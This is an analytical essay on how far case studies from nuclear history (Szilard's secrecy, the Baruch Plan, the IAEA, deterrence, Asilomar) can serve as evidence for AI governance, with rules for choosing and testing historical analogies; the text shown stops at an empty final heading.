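Popular histories often start the Manhattan Project with Albert Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about uranium. According to MIRI, the letter led to a government committee on uranium, but the committee does not appear to have caused the American programme to speed up later. Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed when the bomb was built. He says a similar committee would probably have formed anyway, perhaps in a Navy laboratory that was already interested.

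He also points out that in 1941 British scientists sent the Americans a report concluding that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build, and the chairman of the uranium committee did not share it. A British visitor then persuaded Vannevar Bush of the report's conclusions, and Bush took over the research and sped it up. If the committee had been the driving force, its chairman would probably not have withheld the most encouraging news so far. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein also imagines the bomb's history without Einstein. He grants that such an exercise is not history, but thinks it useful for countering the habit of crediting great men.

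MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but may have mattered little because that project was far behind for unrelated reasons. An action can therefore have a real effect without changing the outcome. That does not make secrecy a bad decision, since nobody in New York in 1939 knew how badly the German project would go. Wellerstein thinks the most lasting result of the secrecy effort was the system for reviewing papers, which developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Szilard and his allies had expected such restrictions to be temporary.

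### The shock of Hiroshima

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to explain the international control of nuclear technology by the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which supposedly convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Röhrlich, who studies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), points out that this agency, the first international nuclear authority, was created only in 1957, more than a decade after the war. Several leading figures of the period doubted that anyone could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

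The motives behind the agency were also mixed. When President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, he presented it as a way to share civilian nuclear technology and prevent the spread of weapons. Röhrlich argues that he also wanted to make nuclear development acceptable despite its risks, draw attention away from its military uses, and shape the new world order. Governments adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not the most reliable ones available.

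The simple story, that shock alone produced international control, comes close to failing a hoop test on timing. If it were true, control should have come while the shock was fresh, but the attempt made then, the Baruch Plan, failed. The shock may still explain why officials discussed international control so seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the destruction of two cities and the memory of a terrible war made radical proposals respectable in 1946. But something else has to explain the agency that officials eventually created. Anyone who expects a visible AI disaster to produce good rules needs evidence that it would lead to serious discussion and that the discussion would lead to good rules.

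### Can one case test a theory?

Political scientists disagree about how much such reasoning can establish. In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that a single observation is a poor test of a causal theory. The researcher may have measured it wrongly or missed another cause, and if the world is partly random, one observation can contradict a true theory or fit a false one. They recommended finding more observations, and valued process tracing as one way to do so.

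They accept that unique events can be explained. One of their examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Scientists found a surprising amount of the rare metal iridium in a thin layer of clay in Italy, and proposed that an asteroid impact had put it there. If the scientists were right, rocks of the same age elsewhere in the world should contain it too, so researchers went and looked. The theory gained support because researchers could check its consequences, even though nobody could compare the Earth with a second one that the asteroid had missed.

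Alexander George and Andrew Bennett answered in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005) that evidence from inside a case does more than add data points. One dated order may settle a question that a hundred newspaper articles leave open. An explanation must also account for every step between the supposed cause and the outcome, and a step that fails counts against it however well the cause and outcome match. Weart's counterfactual fails at the step from knowing about pure graphite to getting some. George and Bennett grant that case studies are better at showing whether and how a factor mattered than how much it mattered.

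Much of this dispute is about what counts as one observation, since both sides would look for the iridium and for Stalin's orders. But King, Keohane and Verba have a point that process tracers can easily miss, because the probabilities in the four tests come from outside the case. A historian who says that a particular order would hardly ever exist if the explanation were false relies on knowledge of what other leaders wrote in other years. The comparison then depends on the historian's background knowledge, which is harder for readers to check than the case itself.

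Bent Flyvbjerg argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that one well-chosen case can support a general conclusion. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether workers who used organic solvents suffered brain damage. The clinic looked for a workplace where the employer followed all the rules on cleanliness and air quality, rather than taking a representative sample. If workers were being harmed even there, workers in less careful workplaces probably were too.

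Flyvbjerg's argument is sound when the researcher knows which way a case is unusual. The Baruch Plan shows how hard that can be to establish. In some ways 1946 was an unusually good moment for international control of atomic weapons, because the United States had a monopoly and was willing to discuss giving it up, and the public had just seen what the weapon could do. If control failed even then, one might expect it to fail almost anywhere. But it was also an unusually bad moment, with Stalin in power and the United States and the Soviet Union in conflict across Europe, so those conditions could equally explain the failure.

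Blatter proposes the more modest aim of "possibilistic generalization", which means using a case to draw conclusions about what can happen elsewhere, not what usually happens. For example, Szilard's two attempts show that competing scientists can agree to censor themselves without a government order, and that one important laboratory can ruin such an agreement by refusing to join.

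## Whether lessons from nuclear history apply to AI

Even if one laboratory's refusal ruined Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, it is weak evidence about AI unless AI laboratories are in a similar position today. This assumption of similarity is the transfer premise, and people rely on it most often when they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that this comparison appears to have become the dominant analogy for AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want restraint draw on the same history when they propose an AI version of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants.

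### What the two cases have to share

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on a discussion site for effective altruists, uses cigarettes to show the usual form of an argument by analogy. The argument is that AI, like cigarettes, may do more harm than good, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI too. This conclusion follows only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough in the relevant ways.

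The relevant features in a historical analogy are the ones that produced the earlier outcome. Inspectors have been able to catch countries building nuclear bombs in secret because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that leave traces. If AI needed a material like that, the lesson about inspections would carry over even if AI resembled nuclear technology in nothing else. Nuclear technology and AI are both dangerous, have peaceful uses and offer a military advantage, but these similarities don't explain how inspectors catch secret bomb programs.

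| What happened with nuclear technology | What probably produced it | Does AI share this? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found secret programmes | Bomb material needs large plants and leaves traces | Partly. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of special chips, but anyone can copy a finished model |
| Soviet spies got the design of the bomb | Many people needed access, and a rival wanted it badly | Yes, and a file is easier to steal |
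| Most countries agreed to do without the bomb | The bomb had one use, and allies or treaties offered something in return | Mostly not. Giving up AI would affect most industries |
| Nobody has used the bomb in war since 1945 | Attackers expected retaliation | Only for some uses. A country often can't tell who is behind a cyberattack |

The entries in the middle column are claims about causes, and historians dispute some of them. The table still shows why nobody can settle in general whether AI is like nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* presents the most common objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology and so differs too fundamentally for the analogy to guide policy. The objection is strong against the third lesson, because a country gives up far more by renouncing a technology with thousands of uses. It hardly affects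 the second, because espionage can succeed whether a technology has one use or many.

### How officials used analogies about Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. They compared it with the Korean War, with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and with France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong found that a single analogy could help them decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake, what they should do, whether it would work, whether it was right and what could go wrong.

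Khong thinks the comparison with Korea mattered most. If Vietnam was another Korea, the North was an invader and American troops could drive it back. The main danger was that China would join the war, as it had in late 1950 when American troops came near its border. This would explain why President Johnson sent troops but increased the pressure gradually, although some of his advisers wanted a much heavier attack at once.

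Officials might have decided for other reasons and used history only to persuade the public. Khong's main reply is that they used the same analogies in private, and that the Korean analogy explains why they chose a gradual war as well as why they chose to fight. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) also quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself while deciding: "To give in = another Munich." He had no one to persuade, so the note is good evidence that he believed the comparison, but weaker evidence that it changed his decision.

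The officials tested some of their analogies harder than others. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed the war and argued that Vietnam was more like Dien Bien Phu. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied with a memo on how the French position in 1954 had differed from the American one. The year before, Ball had listed differences between Vietnam and Korea, including that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion. His colleagues gave that list much less weight. People in AI debates probably do the same, since it is easy to see why a case that favours the other side doesn't apply.

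Khong adds that the lesson of Munich assumes a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check. Anyone who calls a crisis another Munich therefore also predicts that force will work, without having to defend that prediction.

He concludes that historical analogies have generally misled policymakers, because a striking similarity hides important differences. The evidence for this is weaker than his evidence about Vietnam, since scholars have good reason to study decisions that ended badly. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, however, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison helped persuade his brother, the president, to favour a blockade, and the crisis ended without a war.

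### Forty-three works on AI and nuclear history

Hatz searched for works that use nuclear history to advise on AI in two databases of academic publications (Scopus and Web of Science), the preprint server arXiv and the web, using terms such as "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" together with "artificial intelligence". She selected 43 works, all in English, by reading titles, abstracts and introductions and following up reference lists. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that only argue for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

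Hatz sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. Those on the early years of a technology mostly cover 1938 to 1951. In this group, Grace and Ord question how well secrecy works, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it damaged the government's own deliberations.

Writers on international strategy study how rival powers might avoid disaster. Most of them reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is not a weapon. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of the nuclear arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. They found that investing in safety can increase total risk if it leads developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that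 the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both benefited from limiting the spread of the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

The third group proposes international institutions, and the main problem is verifying that countries keep their promises. Baker argues that verification for AI could become manageable, about as hard as it was for nuclear weapons, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also want to control chips, but they point out that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect and that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear equivalent.

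Works on domestic AI safety rules draw more on nuclear power stations than on bombs, and often on other industries too. Some recommend requiring developers to show that their risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear plant operators must. Others recommend liability rules or compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) cites finance, aviation and the electricity grid as industries that largely supervise themselves, with a government agency ready to enforce the rules.

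Scholars across the groups repeatedly list the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is largely software, it changes much faster, private companies lead it, compliance is harder to check, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that these differences matter mainly to people who want to copy a policy, and much less to those who take concepts, warnings or support for bold proposals from nuclear history.

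### Which uses are evidence

Hatz's three uses of history differ in whether they give anyone a reason to believe something about AI, and borrowing concepts does not. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this idea, a country would hold back from racing for superintelligence because it would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. The concept is useful because it raises precise questions, such as whether rivals would notice the race in time and whether they could do enough damage. But nobody can answer those questions by pointing to the apparent success of nuclear deterrence. That depended on missiles that could survive an attack, such as those on hidden submarines, which is not evidence about how easy it is to sabotage a data centre.

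Nuclear strategists had themselves borrowed the concept of deterrence. In *Strange Stability* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, traces it to criminology, where T. B. L. Baker coined the noun in the 1850s for the effect of punishment on potential criminals. Government lawyers brought it into nuclear policy. Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the criminal division of the Justice Department, used it in a September 1951 debate when he called for thousands of atomic weapons.

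People compared deterring aggression with deterring crime to argue for opposite conclusions. In 1946 William Borden, a law student, reasoned that the fear of punishment does not stop ordinary murderers and so would not stop Stalin. In January 1954 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, reasoned that fear of punishment stops burglars and so would also stop aggressors. By then more American commentators agreed with Dulles, but Stalin had died and relations with Moscow were improving, which probably changed more minds than the comparison did.

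A borrowed concept can also imply a policy. Criminologists had long held that a punishment should fit the crime. When the political scientist William Kaufmann applied this idea to the Cold War in November 1954, he concluded that the United States needed more troops and aircraft for non-nuclear war, to answer a small attack with a small response. There were other good arguments for that policy, including that a threat to destroy Moscow over a local war was hard to believe. Still, a reader who accepts "deterrence" or "non-proliferation" as neutral vocabulary for AI may accept a policy without noticing.

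Hatz's second use, warnings, covers two kinds of argument. One is that a nuclear policy failed and would fail for AI too. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues infer from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. This is evidence, but the nuclear and AI cases must be as similar as they would have to be for us to copy a success. Lock-in must have caused the plan to fail, and the conditions that made it do so must also hold for AI. If the plan had several causes of failure, each sufficient alone, as Zaidi and Dafoe think, its failure is weak evidence about lock-in, though offering a rival unequal terms is probably a bad idea anyway.

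The other kind of warning is that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would not work for AI because the technologies differ. Hatz gives the example of the many critiques of an "IAEA for AI". She is right that the insight comes from the differences, but the evidence comes from facts about AI, such as how easily people can copy software. Someone who had never heard of the IAEA could reach the same conclusion from those facts. Nuclear history is useful because it reminds people which facts to check.

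A warning from nuclear history can still apply to AI despite large differences between the two, if those differences all make the problem harder for AI. If inspectors had been unable to count missiles, which are big and sit in known places, nobody should expect them to count copies of a program. This reasoning requires knowing whether each important difference makes the problem harder or easier, and for AI there are differences of both kinds. Software is easier to hide than uranium, but only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, which may make the chips easier to track than the materials for a bomb.

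The last use of nuclear history is to support bold proposals. American officials seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, which shows that a government can discuss such a step. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control partly on these grounds. But the same history contains no example of a government agreeing to international control, so it is better evidence that a radical plan can be discussed than that it can be adopted.

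### Critics of the comparison

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comfort that people find in historical comparisons. He describes people who start from uncertainty, turn to history, and arrive at a story with an unstated happy ending, such as the defeat of fascism or the West's victory in the Cold War. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. He thinks this leads them to underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

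This criticism concerns selection, because the people telling these stories belong to societies that survived the events. It applies less well to the nuclear comparison than to Tooze's other examples, because many use that comparison to frighten people. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tooze could reply that people have so far avoided even nuclear war, but any precedent we can cite is one that people survived.

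Tooze also argues that the economics are different. He describes today's dangerous technologies as driven by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and passes on a colleague's point that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States produced in 1945, so the colleague is surely right. This difference matters a great deal for hopes that governments will halt AI, because stopping would cost them and their voters money, but much less for Ord's argument about spies.

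But the Manhattan Project was only the start of nuclear history. By the 1960s American weapons makers employed large numbers of people and had strong reasons to keep the work going, and President Eisenhower had warned about their influence. Tooze's objection is a reason to compare AI to the arms industry of those years rather than to wartime Los Alamos.

Gibbons makes a narrower criticism, that analysts have paid too little attention to how nuclear weapons and AI compare on command, safety and the Manhattan Project as a model. She finds the analogy partly useful on command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies individually decide to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Many people object to one person having so much power in either case, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. But she stresses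 that a launch kills directly within minutes, while harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it.

The case for requiring a second signature is stronger for AI releases than for nuclear launches. The usual defence of the president's sole authority is that missiles may leave only minutes to respond. A company is rarely under that kind of pressure when it releases a model, so a second signature would do it little harm. However, a chief executive already answers to a board and to the law in ways that a president ordering a launch does not, which weakens the case.

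Lessons about safety are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is, so regulators can set a threshold for risk. Developers train AI models instead of designing them part by part, so they can't list all the ways a model might misbehave. Reactors have also failed in ways their operators didn't expect, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the industry then learned a lot by sharing incident reports. This practice seems likely to transfer to AI better than risk thresholds, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the failure.

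The Manhattan Project had one customer, a clearly defined product, and a desert test that would show whether the product worked. Advanced AI has no comparable finishing line. The project was also a race against a German programme that turned out to be far behind, though the project's leaders could not have known that. Someone who cites it to justify racing China is citing a race that was driven mostly by one side's fears. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs more time to deal with threats from advanced AI, and racing towards a finish that nobody can identify is a poor way to get it.

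*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* refers readers to Matthew Barnett, who has a broader complaint. He thinks people treat analogies as arguments when they are only illustrations, and choose them for the picture they want to give. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee that grows up and attacks its owner could equally have chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised animal can turn dangerous, but not that AI is likely to do so. Barnett accepts analogies as evidence only when someone has looked for every relevant example, and otherwise prefers detailed arguments about AI itself.

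The choice of case also matters within nuclear history. *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which would ruin harvests far from any explosion. Someone who compares AI to nuclear war will try to prevent a single catastrophic event, while someone who compares it to nuclear winter will watch for damage that spreads gradually through many systems.

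Barnett is right that direct evidence about AI should outrank any analogy, and researchers now have a lot of it because they can test how models behave. His objection is weaker against nuclear history than against comparisons with chimpanzees, because Zaidi and Dafoe compare governments with governments, and officials still worry about rivals, secrecy and voters as they did in 1946. There are few direct tests of how states will handle a technology this powerful, since they have only begun to face it. People who extrapolate current trends instead of using analogies also assume that the future will resemble the past, though they rely on recent evidence about AI itself.

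### A contested story about arms control

Some people hope that scientists inside AI companies will restrain them, as scientists are supposed to have restrained the nuclear arms race. Wilson describes the usual account of that history in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). In this account, independent experts discovered "strategic stability", the condition in which neither side would ever strike first, and concluded from it that missiles should be in protected silos and submarines, where they could survive an attack. The experts then used their influence to restrain the military and the arms industry.

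Wilson disputes both parts. He found that strategists wanted to protect their missiles before they had the theory, and that they often used stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He also argues that the scientists represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, and that they always recommended more research and development. They dismissed disarmament as unrealistic and destabilising, a conclusion that suited those institutions. If he is right, the historical record undermines the use of the arms controllers as a precedent for restraint by insiders, even if lessons from nuclear history can apply to AI.

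Wilson's best-known and most disputed example is a 1968 *Scientific American* article in which the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin opposed an American missile defence system. According to *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), Wilson says that they had submitted a draft in favour of the system, that the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it, and that both were earning money from weapons makers at the time.

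In the reply *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026), a historian of nuclear weapons, accuses Wilson of misusing evidence. In 1960 a presidential science committee wrote that there "may be valid arguments" on missile defence, but Wilson reported that there were. Wilson also quoted a 1965 report but left out a warning early in the text that deployment might be to the country's "net disadvantage". In 1969 Garwin wrote to every US senator to oppose the next system, and disclosed in the letter that he had contributed to its concepts. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin did any outside work for defence contractors after about 1952.

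The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' page *Hans Bethe*, which collects the exchange, also lists replies by the physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with both men, by Herbert Lin, and by Garwin's son Tom. Some of these critics have personal reasons to defend the two physicists, but Bernstein's points about the documents don't depend on that. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers. Bernstein wants Wilson to put his copies online.

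These objections mostly concern the motives and honesty of Bethe and Garwin. They don't refute Wilson's more general claim that the theory of stability came after the policy, which he supports with other evidence. The evidence so far supports saying that arms controllers often had ties to the weapons industry, but not that Bethe and Garwin deceived the public.

Matias, who studies technology policy at Cornell, uses Wilson's book to warn that "safety" and "alignment" may now be as flexible as "stability" was, and that AI companies may gain by defining them. He admits that he is neither a historian of science nor a nuclear expert. His analogy depends on AI researchers resembling Wilson's scientists in the ways that mattered. They have a financial interest in how people define these words, but Wilson's scientists could mislead the public because their ties were hidden, whereas many of the best-known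 people in AI safety work openly for AI companies. Matias reasonably suspects undisclosed investments and consulting, but supporting that suspicion would take evidence about particular people. Wilson says only that he has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential people in this role, and that it may take a future historian to find out.

### How the choice of analogue changes the advice

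Vermeer compares nuclear history with the histories of three other technologies instead of relying on it alone. He picked them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, and because they differ from one another. He asked four questions about each. The last two columns of the table apply the same questions to two stages in the life of an AI model.

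| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Training the largest AI models | Using a published AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, but people dispute how large | yes, but people dispute how large |
| Military and civilian uses? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hard for newcomers to enter? | yes | less so over time | no | no | yes | no |
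| Physical things to control? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes, chips | very few |

On all four questions, training the largest models matches nuclear technology and a published model matches encryption. The closest analogue for an AI system can therefore change when its developer publishes it.

Someone who reasons from nuclear technology would probably say that a government should not let a company publish a powerful model for anyone to download. In 1946 the United States put all bomb material and related technical information under a government commission, but the Soviet Union had a bomb three years later. Vermeer notes that later efforts concentrated on materials, tests and missiles because knowledge was so hard to contain.

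Someone who reasons from the internet would let the company publish. The US government paid for the early networks, bought the first versions, then handed the main network to private companies in 1995 and left technical standards to engineers. Vermeer calls this close to a best case for cooperation between government and industry. He also points out that the early internet posed no obvious danger to life, so its history offers little evidence of how a hands-off policy would work for a technology that does pose one.

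The history of encryption is one reason to think a ban would fail. For about two decades, American officials treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, American software companies lost sales, and deliberately weakened versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the spread of software or trained models.

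Genetic engineering offers a precedent for a temporary halt. In the 1970s scientists stopped doing experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they were worried about them. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions, and the work resumed. Following this example, the company would wait until researchers had agreed how to publish safely.

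Vermeer recommends borrowing from nuclear technology if AI turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical things that governments can monitor, and from the internet if the risks are minimal. This is sensible, but it means that choosing between these histories requires knowing the facts about AI first. Someone who knew that AI was dangerous, expensive and easy to monitor would already have most of the case for inspections. History would add some evidence about whether inspections work.

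Vermeer's advice for a third possibility, in which AI is dangerous but cheap to build, is more doubtful. By his own table, this case resembles encryption more than genetic engineering, at least if AI has military uses and there is little hardware to control. Yet he treats encryption only as a warning and suggests that governments may do better to follow the example of genetic engineering. He has good reason not to copy a policy that failed, but he seems to choose genetic engineering partly because it ended well, which is selection by outcome. He needs a separate argument that the same approach would work for a technology more like encryption.

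Vermeer also explains why Asilomar worked, and his reasons suggest that its success would be hard to repeat. The researchers were a fairly small group, agreed that the risks were real, and kept to technical questions of safety. Later attempts to agree about editing human embryos involved more people, more money and deeper moral disagreements. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, against his country's rules, and other researchers had known about the work without stopping it. Vermeer thinks AI lacks the agreement about risk that existed at Asilomar, and notes that many people who signed a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it themselves. Asilomar is good evidence of what researchers can do once they agree about a danger, but it is little help to a government that has to bring about that agreement among competing companies.

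## Standards for using case studies well

Vermeer asked the same four questions about every technology he studied, which is more careful than most arguments from history, but he still seems to have chosen genetic engineering as a model partly because it ended well. Rules for using history work best when an author adopts them before finding out which conclusion they support. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May wrote a well-known set for officials in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The book grew out of a Harvard course for legislators, ambassadors and military officers, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. George and Bennett wrote another set for researchers in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, a chapter of their 2005 book.

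The table lists a working rule for each of the five premises, with its origin.

| Premise | Working rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Trace each claim that carries the argument to a document from the time, and ask a historian of the period what is missing | Historians' corrections, such as those on Kodak and Mexico |
| Foresight | Write down what people knew and expected, with dates, and estimate the odds from that alone | Experiments on hindsight; Neustadt and May's timelines |
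| Selection | Publish the class of cases and the search method before looking at endings, then look for the opposite case | Geddes; George and Bennett |
| Cause | Name a rival cause, and say what each cause should have left in the record | Process tracing |
| Transfer | List likenesses and differences, and keep those that affect the cause | Neustadt and May |

Few arguments need all five rules, since an existence proof or a warning relies on fewer premises than a policy template does.

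### Describing the present first

Neustadt and May advise officials to describe their own situation before they look for a precedent. According to Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a summary of the book for military planners, the official begins by sorting beliefs about the situation into known, unclear and presumed.

One of their examples is a 1979 quarrel over Soviet troops in Cuba. That July a senator told President Carter of rumours that the Soviet Union had combat troops on the island, and satellite photographs confirmed that Soviet units were there. Officials presumed the troops had arrived recently. Frank Church, a senator in a difficult re-election campaign, demanded their immediate withdrawal. Old files then showed that the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962. Meanwhile, Senate support dwindled for SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons that Carter had just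 signed with the Soviet Union. If an official had listed "Soviet troops are in Cuba" as known and "they came recently" as presumed, somebody might have asked when they arrived. The reviewer also blames the quarrel for killing the treaty, which is harder to establish because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December might have killed it anyway.

The same exercise is useful for the claim that the United States must win the race for advanced AI as it won the race for the atomic bomb. One could list as known that American and Chinese companies both train advanced models and that a few factories make the best chips. Whether China's leaders think they are racing for the same goal is unclear. The claim depends most on two presumptions, that the race has a finishing line and that whoever crosses it first stays ahead. The atomic bomb gives little support for a lasting lead, since the Soviet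 Union tested its own four years after the United States did.

Neustadt and May turn to the precedent only then, and list how it resembles the present and how it differs. The list should cover the proposed action as well as the situation. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when the League of Nations failed to stop Germany, Italy and Japan. In both cases, one state had attacked another. But the League had failed to repel invaders and restore borders, so the comparison did not support Truman's later decision to invade North Korea. China entered the war after that invasion.

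An advocate can also write such a list of likenesses and differences. McGeorge Bundy's 1965 memo on France and Vietnam listed many differences and almost no likenesses. One difference was that the French war had been unpopular at home, while American voters had just returned Johnson's administration to power. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Bundy chose France in 1954, on the verge of defeat, when he could have chosen France in 1950 or 1951. Bundy could also have asked what America would look like in 1968 if the war dragged on. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey warned Johnson in February 1965 that political opposition would steadily mount.

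Lists of differences between AI and nuclear technology often include the lack of an event like Hiroshima that produced agreement about AI's dangers, but that could change. Each entry therefore needs a note on how long it is likely to stay true, and someone who disagrees with the author should write one of the lists.

Neustadt and May offer a remedy for stories that start at the dramatic moment. They borrow it from Avram Goldberg, who ran a chain of grocery stores and asked his managers to tell him the story instead of the problem. An official draws a timeline from the earliest date that seems to matter, then asks when, where, what, who, how and why. A Kodak timeline that jumps from the 1975 camera to the bankruptcy supports the usual story, while one that shows every large investment also includes the copiers and the drug company.

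The reviewer concedes that such advice may sound banal but thinks it could prevent some trouble. Neustadt and May support it with successes and fiascos they picked themselves, so their book does not test whether officials who follow the advice make better decisions.

### Asking every case the same questions

George and Bennett call a comparison structured if the researcher asks the same general questions of every case, and focused if those questions cover only what is relevant to the research's purpose. In 1968 the political scientist James Rosenau had complained that case studies of foreign policy did not build on one another because they gave no basis for systematic comparison. Hiring distinguished authors does not solve this problem. Robert Dahl edited a book on political opposition in Western democracies in which each specialist worked without a tight common plan, and he had to find a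 pattern in chapters that were hard to compare. Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell, who edited a study of how the US Senate ratifies arms control treaties, held every author to common guidelines and stepped in when someone departed from them.

For AI, the questions might concern scientists' attempts to restrain their own field. This table puts four questions to three attempts from earlier sections.

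| Question | Fission secrecy, 1939 | Fission secrecy, 1940 | Genetic engineering, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree? | Laboratories in several countries | American physicists | Researchers in many countries |
| Did a leading group refuse? | Yes, Joliot's in Paris | No | No, though some scientists objected |
| Did anyone check compliance? | No | Yes, a committee reviewed papers | Yes, from 1976, when the main US funder issued guidelines |
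| Did the restraint hold? | No | Yes | Yes |

In these cases restraint held when somebody checked compliance, which a reader of the Asilomar story alone would probably not notice. This is only a hypothesis, because three cases cannot separate the effect of checking from other differences, such as the war in 1940. George and Bennett warn researchers not to test a theory on the same data that suggested it. A long questionnaire can also make a weak comparison look scientific, and George and Bennett warn that standard questions achieve little unless they reflect a theory and a clear purpose.

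### Choosing cases by a published rule

The questions are of little use if the author chose the cases for the answers they would give. George and Bennett tell researchers to define the class of events before choosing cases, and not to choose a case because it is interesting or well documented. Most of the cases people cite about AI would not meet this standard. George and Bennett also say that a researcher studying why ceasefires fail can include some that succeeded for contrast.

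A published rule for choosing cases can be short. Suppose an author wants to know whether government approval before sale makes products safer, as Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration assumes. The author could list every American federal agency that gained this power before 1980, and publish the list before looking up any death rates. The list would include aviation's regulator and also agencies that nobody cites. The author would then look for an industry that became much safer without prior approval. American cars are a candidate, because carmakers certify their own vehicles and deaths per mile have fallen by roughly three-quarters since the 1960s. Carmakers still have to meet federal standards, so the case is evidence against the need for prior approval but not against regulation.

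People who search for cases without a rule tend to stop at the first convenient one. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials judged the British port of Milford Haven the most similar site and looked no further. Critics objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Their objection was sound even before a tanker ran aground nearby in 1996 and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

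A published rule does not help much if it is biased. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tried to predict the outcome of the alarm over global warming from earlier alarms. They searched the literature, asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest cases, screened them by written criteria and scored the 26 that remained. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". He had worked on one of the 26 cases, the warning that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had scored that warning as wrong in direction, as if radon protected people, although researchers attribute several thousand American cancers a year to it.

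A reader of Gelman's post pointed out that none of the 26 alarms had scored as accurate. Green and Armstrong had asked their experts for cases of "widespread alarm", which may have contributed, because people seldom call a warning an alarm once it has come true. Another reader, who knew the radon research, rescored the radon case and changed two of its five entries, including the rating of government policy as harmful. An author can expose such disagreement before publication by having an opponent score the cases independently and printing both sets of scores.

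### Checking the record

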